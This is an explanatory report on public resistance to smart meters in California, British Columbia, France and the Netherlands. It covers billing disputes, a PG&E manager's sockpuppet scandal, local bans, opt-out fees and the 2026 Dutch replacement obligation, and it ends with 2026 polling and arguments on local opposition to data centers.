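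The staff member called it the "worst case scenario" because the known faulty meters raised bills and were all in homes in the Central Valley, the hot region that includes Bakersfield. The faults added only about 2% to a monthly bill, or $6 on a bill of $300. CBS San Francisco (2011) reported that refunds averaged $40, plus a $25 credit. Structure's main conclusion, that the meters did not cause the 2009 jump in bills, therefore still holds. But customers who had suspected that the meters overcharged in hot weather now knew that a few of them did.

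In July 2011 the commission's own consumer advocates, the Division of Ratepayer Advocates, gave up trying to check the Structure Group's report. Their letter to the commissioners, *The Structure Group Investigation and Report on PG&E's SmartMeters* (2011), warned that "problems may persist" and complained that the report had not identified what caused the high bills. The office had sent Structure a detailed list of questions, but Structure replied that its contract had ended and referred the office to 40 gigabytes of raw data.

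Some of the office's questions were good. For example, it asked about a passage in the report which implied that 86% of the households had used no more than 110% of their 2006 amount. Elsewhere, the report claimed that 86% had used less than in 2006, which would be stronger evidence that the meters were accurate. An answer might have cleared this up quickly.

### The manager who called himself Ralph

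William Devereaux ran PG&E's smart meter program and represented it publicly, appearing at town meetings and forums 16 times in a year. In 2010 he also posted on opponents' websites under the name "Ralph Florea". *Investigation Report of Pacific Gas & Electric Company's Violation* (Poschl, 2012), prepared for the commission's consumer protection staff, reconstructs what Devereaux did.

In July, Devereaux commented on a blog by Joshua Hart, founder of the group Stop Smart Meters, that decades of study had found no biological effects from radio fields. In August he taunted Hart after a protest at a PG&E yard. By September he had joined a private email group for opponents in Marin County, north of San Francisco, and was writing to its members to discredit Hart. He forwarded messages from the groups to colleagues at PG&E, including his boss and a director in the legal department.

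On November 4 he asked to join the EMF Safety Network's discussion group, saying he lived in Oakland and wanted to help, but his email program attached his real name. The moderator, Sandi Maurer, asked if he was the head of PG&E's smart meter program and added that the group would love his help in getting a moratorium. PG&E was opposing the network in a case before the commission at the time.

The press reported the story on November 9, and Devereaux resigned the next day. He had said he was trying to understand what opponents thought. That could explain why he read their messages under a false name, but not why he also used it to argue with them. Poschl concluded that senior managers had either approved of the deception or tolerated it, since several had received the forwarded emails.

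In April 2013 the commission approved a settlement under which PG&E paid the state $390,000 and agreed to train its staff and improve its social media policies (CPUC, 2013). The payment was about eight cents for each electric meter in the program. The press release did not include a finding on what senior managers had known.

Devereaux's comments about radio exposure mostly matched the scientific evidence. But once his identity came out, opponents had good reason to discount anything PG&E told them about safety, even when it was true.

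### Local bans

Some local governments had already begun to ban the meters. In January 2011, Santa Cruz County, south of San Francisco, adopted a ban under which installing a smart meter could be a misdemeanor. In proposing the ban to the board, county supervisor Leopold (2011) wrote that PG&E and the commission had not answered repeated requests and that this "apparent indifference to public concern" left no alternative. Marin County voted 4–0 for a one-year ban the same month. KQED reported that Marin officials admitted they had no authority over the meters and that one supervisor called the vote "a political action". They hoped PG&E would pause anyway, as it had after earlier bans in Santa Cruz County and the town of Fairfax.

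PG&E kept installing meters. Santa Cruz County's sheriff refused to enforce the ban because he thought the commission's policy overrode it and did not want to give installers criminal records for doing their jobs. Opponents started a petition to remove him from office. Watsonville did fine PG&E for breaking the city's moratorium, according to Good Times' *Meters on the Mind*.

The legality of the bans depended on preemption, in which a higher level of government takes a decision away from a lower one. California's constitution bars cities and counties from regulating matters over which the legislature has given power to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). After Sebastopol passed a moratorium in February 2013, the commission's general counsel cited this clause in a letter telling the city that its ban was unlawful (CPUC, 2013).

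Santa Cruz County relied on another part of the constitution, which lets local governments protect health and safety, and on its 1955 agreement with PG&E over the use of public streets. Hart pointed out in 2011 that no judge had ruled on the question. But the clause about the commission is more specific, and regulating utility equipment is the commission's job, so the bans probably had no legal force.

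Several counties and towns then asked the commission to let them refuse the meters on behalf of their residents, noting that it already gave local governments a say over where phone companies put cellular transmitters. In December 2014 the CPUC (2014) rejected the request and left the choice to individual customers, who could opt out for a fee.

### Would opponents have objected anyway?

Structure assessed whether the meters and bills were accurate, as the commission had asked. But by late 2010 much of the dispute was about whether the company listened to its customers and was honest with its critics, which an accuracy test cannot show.

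Perhaps PG&E would have faced much the same campaign even if it had behaved impeccably, because people who feared radio fields would have objected anyway. The opponents were few. The CPUC put complaints at less than 0.02% of nearly six million installations, San Diego Reader reported. PG&E first expected 145,800 customers to opt out but later cut its forecast to 54,000, about 1% of the electric meters in the program, according to a proposed CPUC decision. Opponents had organized months before anyone exposed Devereaux, so his deception can't have started the movement.

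The switch from bills to health at the September meeting seems to support this, but different people may have been objecting, rather than the same people changing their argument. The complaints about bills came mainly from the San Joaquin Valley, while the bans came mostly from the coast. Nobody seems to have recorded whether the report satisfied the customers who complained about their bills in 2009, or whether any of them later joined the health campaign. Interviewing the same customers before and after the report would have shown this.

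Comparing California's utilities would be another way to test whether PG&E's conduct led customers to refuse the meters. Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric installed smart meters under the same commission, and their customers pay the same fees to opt out. If a fixed minority objects whatever the company does, a similar share of customers should have refused at each utility. If PG&E's conduct mattered, a larger share of its customers should have refused, and that share should have risen after November 2010. Almost all the early complaints did come from PG&E's area, but that area also had the heat wave and steep rates, and its coastal counties might have been unusually receptive to the health campaign under any utility.

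A committed minority probably explains why the health objections outlasted every reassurance, but not why San Francisco, TURN and the commission's own consumer advocates wouldn't accept the report. Their case did not depend on radio fields. They asked for a chance to question the people who wrote it.

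## Did opt-outs and redesign settle the smart meter dispute?

Proving the meters were accurate did not end the dispute in California. By 2012, regulators there and in several other states were letting customers refuse them. The Dutch redesigned their system after parliament blocked it. British Columbia and France went ahead despite local objections. A response worked well if most of the meters were installed without much delay and people stopped fighting about them.

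### Paying to refuse

All seven US states that Hess studied had an opt-out by 2013. The legislature created Vermont's, a utility created Michigan's, and utility commissions ordered the rest. The price of opting out varied widely.

| Place | Charge for refusing | Cost in the first year | Share of customers refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | None | $0 | 4% |
| Maryland | None for postponing installation | $0 | About 3% asked to postpone |
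| Maine | $40, then $12 a month | $184 | 1% |
| Nevada | $53, then $9 a month | $161 | About 0.6% on a postponement list |
| California | $75, then $10 a month | $195 | About 1% (PG&E's forecast) |
| Oregon (Portland General Electric) | $51 a month | $612 | No figure |

Refusal was about four times as common in Vermont as in Maine, which fits the idea that fees discourage people. If the fee explained the whole gap, three quarters of Vermont's refusers would have taken the meter rather than pay $184. Some of them wouldn't have cared much, and others would have cared but couldn't have afforded the fee. Two states are too few to show how much of the gap the fee explains, since they also differed in how the opt-out came about and how organized the opponents were.

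Utilities charge an opt-out fee because smart meters save money by ending visits from meter readers, and those visits must continue for the few scattered customers who refuse. This reasoning is sound, but weaker where customers could read the meter themselves. The Center for Electrosmog Prevention, a Californian campaign group that Hess cites, reported that customers who had read their own meters for as long as 30 years could no longer do so after opting out. It also said that some had taken a day off work to let in a meter reader who never came.

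After opponents won the right to refuse smart meters, many of them began to fight the fees for refusing. Campaigners in Maine backed one bill to abolish the fee and another to bring back mechanical meters and support local renewable energy. In Michigan, the attorney general called Detroit Edison's proposed fees excessive, and opponents challenged them in the state's court of appeals. A Michigan legislator also introduced a bill to abolish the fees and limit how often a utility could read a meter. The city council in Ashland, Oregon, let residents refuse free of charge.

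The fee also led to the most important court case about opt-outs. In 2011 opponents told Maine's utility commission that installing the meters violated their property rights. The commission allowed an opt-out with a fee, and the opponents appealed to the state's supreme court. In 2012 the court sided with the commission on most points but ordered it to address health and safety. The judges held that the commission could not call the fee reasonable without deciding whether the meters were safe, which it had declined to do. If the meters were dangerous, the fee would be a charge for avoiding the danger. The commission then held the inquiry opponents had wanted and concluded in 2014 that the system was safe. The court upheld that conclusion in 2016.

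Opt-outs did well if judged by installation. At least 96% of customers took the meter wherever figures exist, and nothing in Hess's cases suggests that the right to refuse slowed a rollout. Hess thought some opponents would lose interest once they had opted out, because the meter would then seem like a consumer choice, much like having Wi-Fi at home. But he found that organized campaigns tended to move on to related issues, and he expected more customers to refuse if fees disappeared or a serious privacy violation came to light.

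### What one household's refusal leaves in place

The strongest objection to opt-outs is that they change only a household's own meter. Someone who keeps an old meter still lives next to people who have new ones, so Hess expected opt-outs to satisfy people worried about privacy more than people worried about health.

How much refusing a smart meter reduces a person's exposure depends on where the other meters are. In open space, a meter 30 feet away exposes a person to a ninth as much radio energy as the same meter at ten feet, so somebody in a detached house removes most of the exposure by refusing. In an apartment building with 20 meters on one wall, refusing one removes about a twentieth. Reducing exposure will not satisfy people who fear harm at any level, as many campaigners did.

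Households that refuse a smart meter still help pay for the program. British Columbia spent about a billion Canadian dollars on roughly 1.7 million meters, or nearly 600 dollars each, and households that kept their old meters shared that cost through their rates. In a state with an opt-out fee, a household that refuses pays the fee as well. A household with a mechanical meter is also no safer from an attack on the grid, since its power comes through the same lines and substations as everyone else's.

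An opt-out addresses the privacy objection fairly well, the health objection partly, and the cost and security objections hardly at all. The local governments that asked California's commission for the right to refuse the meters on behalf of whole communities were trying to address the objections that opt-outs left unresolved.

### British Columbia: force, then consent for the last 5%

British Columbia set the 2012 deadline, kept the project away from the utilities commission, and at first let its utility, BC Hydro, install meters without an opt-out. Opponents locked their old meters and put up signs. BC Hydro caused widespread outrage when it wrote to tell them that it would break the barriers and install the meters anyway. The opposition New Democrats promised to hand the program to the commission if they won power.

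Opponents then tried other institutions. Citizens for Safe Technology told the province's human rights tribunal that wireless meters violated the rights of people sensitive to radio fields. The tribunal told the group to narrow its claim to people who had a medical diagnosis and a doctor's advice to avoid wireless technology. In 2011 the Union of BC Municipalities voted for a moratorium, which BC Hydro ignored. By 2013, 59 municipalities had passed resolutions for a moratorium or an opt-out, many based on a model text that asked for "safer alternatives at no cost" to customers.

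In January 2013 BC Hydro agreed not to install the remaining 85,000 meters without the homeowners' permission. By then it had installed 1.7 million, about 95% of the total. It refused to remove any already in place, and that July a yoga instructor with health concerns sued to have them removed. BC Hydro soon began charging households that kept an old meter just over 30 Canadian dollars a month.

On installation and delay this looks like a success, since the utility had nearly finished by its deadline. The 85,000 homes were just under 5% of the planned total, close to Vermont's 4%, so compulsory installation seems to have left about as many holdouts as a free opt-out did. In one part of the province, though, 18.3% refused, far more than in any of the US states. The late concession was also unfair, because it gave a choice to households that had blocked the installer but not to those that had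 objected and still obeyed the letter.

*Smart Metering Initiatives* (Curson, 2013) compared BC Hydro and PG&E with Portland General Electric and the province of Ontario, which met little or no backlash. Curson recommended pilot projects, a staged rollout, and review by an outside regulator with public hearings, all of which give people time to raise problems before the meters are installed. Four cases can't show which of these made the difference, and the utilities did not answer Curson's requests for interviews. But Portland General Electric had the highest fee in the table above, which suggests that the backlash depended less on the fee for refusing a meter than on how the company introduced the meters. Even so, Hess found an opposition group of about 100 members in Oregon, and the fees there were controversial.

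### France: compulsion that held

French opponents also turned to their local governments. Enedis, which runs most of the country's local power grid, began mass installation of its Linky meter at the end of 2015, and several hundred mayors and municipal councils tried to ban or suspend it. Many cited health and privacy.

Radio fields were among French campaigners' main complaints about Linky meters, even though the meters communicate over power lines. This casts some doubt on Hess's suggestion that power-line meters cause less worry about health than radio ones. He pointed to Idaho, where the utility used wired meters and he found no organized opposition. But Idaho Power also read its meters only four times a day and did not sell customer data, so privacy might explain the calm there as well as wiring does.

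In July 2019 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled against the commune of Cast in Brittany. The commune had transferred responsibility for electricity distribution to a larger public body, so its council no longer had any say over the meters. The mayor could not use general powers over public order and safety either, because national authorities regulate the meters' emissions. The French bans failed because of preemption, much as California's had.

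Individuals did slightly better. In April 2019 a lower court in Bordeaux ruled against most of about 200 plaintiffs but ordered Enedis to fit filters for 13 who had medical certificates of sensitivity to electromagnetic fields. The tribunal in British Columbia had ruled similarly, allowing relief for people with a diagnosis but not for people with a general objection.

By the end of 2021 about nine in ten French homes had a Linky meter, roughly on schedule. The rest have faced financial pressure. From 2023, households without one paid €8.30 every two months if they had not sent in a reading for a year. Since August 2025 nearly all households that keep an old meter have paid €6.48 every two months, or about €39 a year, and those that don't send in readings pay more. This is about a quarter of what Maine's monthly fees added up to in a year. Maine presented its fee as the price of a right to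 opt out, whereas the French charge came after years of people being told they had no right to refuse.

France shows that a government with firm legal authority can install the meters despite hundreds of local bans. The rulings settled who had the power to decide, but did not address whether mayors and residents should have had a say beforehand.

### The Netherlands: parliament sends the meter back

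The Netherlands had the longest delay and made the largest changes. In January 2008 the government sent parliament the first of two bills that would have put a smart meter in every home. The meter would send hourly gas readings and 15-minute electricity readings to the grid operator, which would pass them to the energy supplier. The operator could also cut off the supply remotely. Refusing a meter would be an economic offense, punishable by a fine of up to €17,000 or up to six months in prison.

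The Dutch data protection authority objected that the bill broke national data protection law. The minister responded by requiring consent before suppliers could see hourly or 15-minute readings, though they would still get daily ones. The authority was satisfied, and the lower house passed both bills in July 2008.

The Dutch consumers' association was not satisfied and commissioned two legal scholars, Cuijpers and Koops, to test the plan against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and the home. *Smart metering and privacy in Europe* (Cuijpers and Koops, 2012) describes the test as four questions: whether the meter interferes with privacy; whether the interference has a basis in law; whether it serves one of the interests Article 8 lists, such as the country's economic well-being or the prevention of crime; and whether it is necessary in a democratic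 society. The last question is the hardest because the government must show a pressing social need, benefits in proportion to the intrusion, and no less intrusive way to get them.

The bills failed on that last question. Their main purpose was to help people save energy, and a display inside the home could do that without sending readings outside the house. Grid operators might manage with anonymous or combined data. Greater efficiency was a benefit but not a pressing need. The government had offered too little evidence of energy fraud to justify a remote switch in every home.

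The Dutch Senate took up these points in the spring of 2009. The compulsory rollout and the threat of prison alarmed senators most. The minister said she would handle refusals "in a practical way" but did not rule out prosecution. The Senate can accept or reject a bill but cannot amend it, so on April 7 it refused to pass the two bills unless the minister changed them through additional legislation.

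The revised law passed in February 2011 and gave households four choices:

- keep the old meter;
- take a smart meter but have the grid operator stop reading it;
- take a smart meter with the standard readings, which are once a year for the bill, once every two months for a usage summary, and when the household moves or changes supplier;
- agree to more detailed readings, with the right to withdraw consent at any time.

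Grid operators could also take readings they needed for technical management of the network. They later gave up the remote switch as well.

Cuijpers and Koops's approval of the new law is not independent, because their own study helped bring about the changes. They did include the best argument on the other side, from two other legal scholars, Knyrim and Trieb. Knyrim and Trieb argued that, according to most studies, smart metering pays for itself only if the vast majority of households take part, so a legal obligation is the safest basis for it. Cuijpers and Koops replied that a government would have to prove this for its own country, and that an economic case might still not outweigh the right to privacy.

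The block lasted less than two years, from April 2009 to February 2011. The government then began the rollout on a small scale and decided only in 2014 to offer a meter to every home. Nearly three million households had one by the end of 2016, and Van Aubel and Poll thought the country was on course for the European Union's target of 80% by 2020. So the redesign slowed the rollout without preventing it.

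Opt-outs and redesign changed the conflict but did not make everybody want the meter. The right to refuse, the issue that had stopped the law in 2009, became an ordinary choice on a form. In 2017 about 10% of consumers refused a meter and another 2% had the readings turned off, according to figures that Van Aubel and Poll cite. That is a higher share than in any US state with figures, but refusing was free and required no justification. One in five refusers cited press reports that smart meters were inaccurate, a worry that the privacy reforms could not have removed.

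### The Dutch right to refuse, withdrawn in part

That right lasted until the end of 2025. Cuijpers and Koops had warned that it might not survive because the European target could lead the government to pressure people who refused, but the pressure eventually came because of solar panels.

The new Dutch Energy Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Every small connection must now have a suitable meter, and grid operators must report customers who don't let them install one, according to a report by the energy minister published with the advice of the Raad van State (2025), the government's legal advisory council. A suitable meter records electricity taken from the grid separately from electricity fed back into it, which is the reason Netbeheer Nederland, the grid operators' association, gives for the obligation.

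Separate readings matter because of net metering, a rule that lets households with solar panels subtract the electricity they feed into the grid from what they take out. Suppose a household takes 3,000 kilowatt-hours in a year, mostly in the evenings and in winter, and feeds back 2,500 on sunny days. An old meter's disc turns backward when power flows out, so by the end of the year it has advanced by only 500. At 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, the household owes €125. While net metering lasts, a new meter leads to the same bill, because the supplier subtracts one reading from the other.

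Net metering ends on January 1, 2027. If the supplier then pays five cents for each kilowatt-hour fed back, a household with separate readings owes €750 for the electricity it took and gets €125 for what it supplied, so it pays €625. A household with a disc meter would still appear to have used 500 kilowatt-hours and would owe €125, so it would keep net metering at other customers' expense. Zonnefabriek's *End of exercise for the reversing meter* (2026), from a company that sells solar panels, adds that grid operators need more detailed data to keep a network with so many small generators stable. That is an argument for remote reading, though, which is still voluntary.

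Dutch consumers can no longer refuse to have an old meter replaced, according to the minister's written reply to parliament, *Vragen van het lid Van den Berg (JA21)* (Tweede Kamer, 2026). If they object to remote reading, they can ask the grid operator to turn off the smart meter's communication function, or choose a "digital meter", which measures electricity drawn from and fed into the grid but isn't read remotely. Either way, they must send their readings to the supplier themselves. The privacy protection that the Senate won therefore remains largely in place.

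More people may use the protection in future. Surveys by the research firm CE Delft (2026) on network charges that vary by time of day found that at most 15% of consumers would consider turning off their smart meter's transmissions. Fewer would probably do so.

Enforcement is milder than in the 2008 plan. The grid operator writes to the household, which can have the meter replaced for free if it makes an appointment within six weeks. After that, the operator may charge for installation and informs the national inspectorate for digital infrastructure, the RDI. A household that ignores the RDI's reminders can receive an order backed by penalty payments. RDI's *Vervanging oude energiemeter* (2026) sets these at €100 for a household without solar panels and €550 for one with them. Inspectors check every three weeks and can collect the penalty three times, up to €300 or €1,650. They can then start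 again with higher amounts, and paying does not end the obligation to have the meter replaced.

The inspectorate based the amounts on what a household currently gains by delaying. In the example above, keeping the old meter for a year would save €500 once net metering ends, so three payments of €550 would cancel more than three years of savings. The Dutch government no longer treats refusal as a crime but tries to make it unprofitable.

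It is too early to say whether the Dutch fines for refusing a new meter will work. Grid operators are to replace the last old meters by the end of 2027, according to NL Times' *Dutch households refusing smart meters face fines up to €1,650* (2026). Drimble's *Inspectie stuurt weigeraars van de digitale meter een dwangsom* (2026) reports that about half a million Dutch homes still had a disc meter at the start of 2026. Hart van Nederland's *Weigeraars digitale energiemeter riskeren dwangsom van 1.650 euro* (2026) gives the same number for households with solar panels that are refusing a new meter. Drimble's version is more plausible, since the letters are going out in stages through 2026 and 2027 and many owners of old meters have not yet had a chance to refuse.

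The motive for resisting has also changed. In 2009 the dispute was about what a supplier could learn from a household's readings, whereas NL Times describes households that keep their old meters because they profit from them. Neither a better explanation of the privacy rules nor an opt-out from remote reading, which they already have, will persuade them. There is a good case for compulsion, because one household's refusal passes a cost to others. But the government has also withdrawn a right that helped to get the law through the Senate, and people who accepted the 2011 compromise in good faith have some reason to ask how long the remaining choices will last.

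A new dispute had already begun when the obligation took effect. At the end of 2025 Dutch newspapers reported that grid operators would buy parts for millions of future meters from Kaifa, a Chinese company. The contract covers about 7.9 million measuring modules worth €593 million, 60% from Kaifa and 40% from Sagemcom of France. A member of parliament asked how the government would ensure that citizens did not have to accept a meter whose risks nobody had openly assessed. The minister answered that the module only measures electricity, has no switch and does not handle communication with the grid operator, and that the French supplier could take over the whole order if necessary. The grid operators' audit reports are confidential because they contain commercially sensitive information. Households replacing a disc meter now will mostly get the current model, because the existing stock should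 last until the autumn of 2027, according to the Tweede Kamer document.

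## Why do residents oppose data centers?

Researchers who study smart meter opposition have to rely on newspapers, campaign websites and a few surveys. Pollsters have followed data centers much more closely. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counts 145 American polls on the subject in 2026 alone. On November 3, supporters of restrictions won 46 of 47 local ballot measures.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of 1,320 adult citizens surveyed in June and July 2026 opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. Only 14% supported them. Majorities of Democrats (69%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%) were opposed. Adults under 30 were the most opposed age group, at 70%, although young people usually welcome new technology more than older people do.

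Opposition grew just as fast in other polls. The share of Americans who opposed a data center within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October, according to POLITICO's *Poll: Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026). In Wisconsin, the share of people who thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits rose from 55% in October 2025 to 70% in February 2026, according to Marquette Today's *Insight from the Marquette Law School Poll goes beyond election contests* (2026). Democrats and Republicans held almost the same view in October, but by February the Democratic share had risen from 56% to 85%, while the Republican share stayed at about 55%. By August 2026, 78% of the state's registered voters thought the costs outweighed the benefits, The Center Square reported.

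Pew Research Center surveyed 8,512 adults in January for *How Americans view data centers' impact in various areas* (2026). More people said data centers were mostly bad than mostly good for the environment (39% to 4%), home energy costs (38% to 6%) and the quality of life nearby (30% to 6%). More people said they were mostly good than mostly bad for local jobs (25% to 15%) and local tax revenue (23% to 12%).

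The information-deficit view has reappeared in the dispute over data centers. Fortune (2026) quotes Wannie Park, who runs a company that manages energy for data centers, calling opponents "uninformed stakeholders". But in Pew's *Americans who have heard more about data centers are more negative about their effects*, 67% of those who had heard a lot thought data centers were bad for home energy costs, against 42% of those who had heard a little. Raimi and Carrico found a similar pattern with smart meters and health. The same caution applies here, because people who have heard a lot about data centers in 2026 have probably heard a lot of criticism.

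### How the question changes the answer

In March 2026 Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed a local data center, while Annenberg's survey from the same weeks found 49%. One likely reason for the gap is that only Annenberg offered a neutral answer. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* lists four answers, from strongly favor to strongly oppose, and almost everybody chose one. Without Annenberg's neutral answers, the two results nearly match.

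ITIF, a think tank that wants more data centers, published one of the lowest figures in *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), based on a survey by the polling firm Public First.

| Survey | Oppose | Support | Neither or unsure | Opponents among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 49% | 21% | 30% | 70% |
| Gallup, March 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 72% |
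| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 61% | 14% | 25% | 81% |
| ITIF, August 2026 | 46% | 26% | 28% | 64% |

The neutral option explains only part of the gap, since the ITIF result is still lower than the others. But opponents clearly outnumber supporters in all four surveys, which differ mostly in how many people have no firm view.

Distance matters too, though less than the phrase "not in my backyard" suggests. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. The Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *More Than Half of New Jerseyans Say Data Center Costs Outweigh the Benefits* (2026) found 62% opposed to one in the state, 64% to one in a neighboring county and 72% to one in their town. Opposition was 13 points higher for the town than for the state in one poll and 10 points higher in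 the other, so most people who oppose a data center in their town don't want one elsewhere in New Jersey either. Opposition is also more intense close to home, with 54% "strongly" opposed to one in their town, compared with 39% for the state.

Only 8% of opponents live beside a data center, according to Fortune's *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle* (2026), so the polls mostly measure what people expect a data center to be like.

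Questions about voting are especially sensitive to wording. Before the November elections, in a survey that OpenAI paid for, the polling firm TrueDot asked half its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes, Lundry reports. By contrast, opposition to data centers stayed above 60% whether Caltech researchers compared a data center's electricity use with that of 100,000 homes or an aluminum smelter.

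### What people argue on Reddit

In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) studied what people wrote unprompted on Reddit, whereas polls mostly offer people a list of reasons. They searched for terms such as "data center" and "server farms", removed irrelevant and very short posts, and kept 798 posts with 102,328 comments from more than a decade. They then used DeepSeek v3.1, an open-source language model, to label each post as for data centers, against them or neither.

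Of the posts, 57% took no position, about 31% opposed data centers, and 12% favored them. Opposing posts drew 43,946 comments and favorable posts drew 5,154, partly because there were more opposing posts. The average opposing post also drew more than three times as many comments as the average favorable one (about 180 versus 54).

Software sorted 243 opposing posts into four groups.

| Argument | Posts | Share |
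|---|---|---|
| Use of scarce resources, mainly water and electricity | 104 | 42.8% |
| Contested siting and secrecy | 83 | 34.2% |
| Political opposition, including calls for a national pause | 31 | 12.8% |
| Political and corporate accountability (who benefits and who pays) | 20 | 8.2% |

Five posts fit none of the groups. The groups share a good deal of vocabulary, with "electricity" among the top terms in three of them. A post about siting might complain that officials were trying to attract a data center while warning of blackouts, which is also a complaint about resources.

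The labeling rules probably enlarged the resources group. They counted as opposition any post that raised concerns about water, electricity, money or health, and any news that a town had rejected a project, so somebody who shared an article about water use could be labeled an opponent. The software also sorted the model's one- or two-sentence explanations of its labels, not the posts themselves. The percentages describe only 243 posts, because nobody sorted the 102,328 comments by argument.

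Those labels were reasonably accurate. Two engineers labeled 300 posts by hand, and their labels matched each other at 0.786 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's labels matched theirs at 0.656. The model did worse on favorable posts, and Koyama and colleagues kept only 12 of the 96 when they looked for people's reasons for support.

Social media can show which arguments circulate, when they appear and which ones spread. Phrases about water use, for example, became distinctive in 2025. Social media can't show how common a view is in a town, because Reddit users are not a sample of its residents and may live far from the site. Popularity is also misleading, because the phrases that drew the most engagement in opposing posts came from three news stories, one about Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a national pause, while the largest group of posts was about water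 and power. Still, the order of concerns in the posts is close to what Gallup found when it asked opponents for their reasons in their own words, and half of those opponents mentioned the use of resources.

### Electricity bills

When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, higher electricity bills came first, at 23%. In a University of Houston poll that Lundry cites, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bill. A large customer can raise other customers' bills.

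Data centers can raise residents' electricity bills by driving up the price of generating capacity. PJM, the company that runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available when demand peaks in a future year. It accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity, then pays every accepted plant the price of the last one. For example, if 100 plants of equal size meet existing demand and each offers its capacity for $50, customers pay $5,000. If a data center makes one more plant necessary and that plant's offer is $250, all 101 plants get $250 and the total is $25,250. The existing customers' cost rises fivefold, though the data center uses only about 1% of the capacity.

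In PJM's capacity auction for the year that began in June 2025, the price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day. A household that draws two kilowatts at the peak would pay about $16 a month, up from less than $2, if its supplier passed on the whole cost. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centers accounted for $9.3 billion of the auction's $14.7 billion total. Plant closures and a change in how PJM rated plants' reliability also raised the price. High prices should attract new power plants and bring the price down again, but plants take years to build and connect.

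Data centers can also raise household bills through the cost of the grid. A utility that builds lines and substations for a data center recovers the cost from its customers under rules that the utility commission approves. If the rules spread the cost widely, households pay part of it. If the data center closes early or uses less power than its owner forecast, households may be left paying for equipment that nobody needs. In 2025 Virginia's main utility, Dominion, had contracts connected with 40 gigawatts of data center capacity, nearly three times the state's maximum power production, according to OPB's *Virginia is for … data centers?* (2025). Some of those projects may never open.

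A new customer can also lower bills. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, so higher sales spread it over more kilowatt-hours. If a grid costs $1 billion a year and delivers 10 billion kilowatt-hours, the average grid cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center that buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and adds $100 million in annual costs lowers that average to about 9.2 cents, while one that adds $400 million raises it to about 11.7 cents. The average stays the same if the added cost is $200 million, or 10 cents for each new kilowatt-hour. A data center is therefore most likely to lower bills where the grid has spare capacity, or where the data center pays for what the utility builds to serve it.

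Virginia has more data centers than any other state. In 2024, its legislature's audit commission found that data centers were paying their full share of electricity costs under existing rates, but estimated that growth in demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040.

Companies reply that they will cover the cost. Koyama and colleagues report that Microsoft promised in January 2026 to seek rates that keep the expense of serving its data centers off residential bills. The federal government also has voluntary agreements with technology companies to build or supply their own power. Opponents can fairly point out that companies can change voluntary promises. A special tariff for large customers is harder to escape, and a proposed settlement in Duke Energy's rate case in the Carolinas commits the parties to file one.

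Electricity bills may matter less to residents than they seem to. In November 2025 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how a large data center would affect their area and whether they would support it. People who thought it would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support it than those who thought it would raise them. About half of that difference disappeared after accounting for views on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). Expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor. But this measure is vague, and people who already dislike a project will probably expect it to make life nearby worse.

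### Water, noise, air, land and jobs

**Water.** Many data centers use water for cooling because evaporation removes heat efficiently. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers used 355 million gallons in 2021, 29% of the city's total. Closed-loop systems reuse the same water and air cooling needs almost none, but both can take more electricity, so a town that insists on saving water may add to the load on its grid. Amazon says it withdraws an average of 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing across its data centers. At that rate, a 100-megawatt facility would need about 76,000 gallons a day, roughly what 250 American homes use. But a town can't use a worldwide average to predict how much one building will take from its supply in a dry August. Google promised in June 2026 to publish each location's water use every year and to use air cooling or recycled water where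 supplies are at high risk.

**Noise.** Johnson (2026) reports in *"You sold us out!" Vineland residents keep fighting anyway* that a family in Vineland, New Jersey, told a radio station that a constant hum from a data center a mile away was shaking their daughter's windows. This is the family's account, not a measurement, but a measurement might not have settled the matter, because most noise rules use a scale that gives less weight to low notes, which people hear less well. A 65-decibel hum at 63 hertz, about the pitch of a low note on a bass guitar, counts as only about 39 decibels on that scale, below most towns' night limit. Operators can truthfully say that data centers rarely break noise ordinances, as the Virginia auditors found, but people a few hundred yards away may still hear a constant hum all night.

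**Air pollution.** Data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts. The Virginia auditors found that generators in the north of the state emitted only about 7% of what their permits allowed, and that data centers accounted for less than 4% of the region's nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, warns that generators may run more often as data centers strain the grid. Permanent on-site power plants are a bigger worry. One Reddit post in Koyama and colleagues' collection describes a plan for a 225-megawatt gas plant with 15 turbines to supply the first phase of a data center in Independence, Missouri. Such a plant would run routinely, so the figures for backup generators are a poor guide to its emissions.

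**Land.** The council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers in February 2026. In the ITIF survey, Public First asked people to imagine a nearby site with no other viable use, and 49% preferred to leave it empty, while 33% chose the data center. Developers often argue that the land has no better use, so this finding suggests their argument won't persuade many opponents. These respondents may simply like open land, but 58% of people in the same survey supported new local housing and 44% supported a warehouse.

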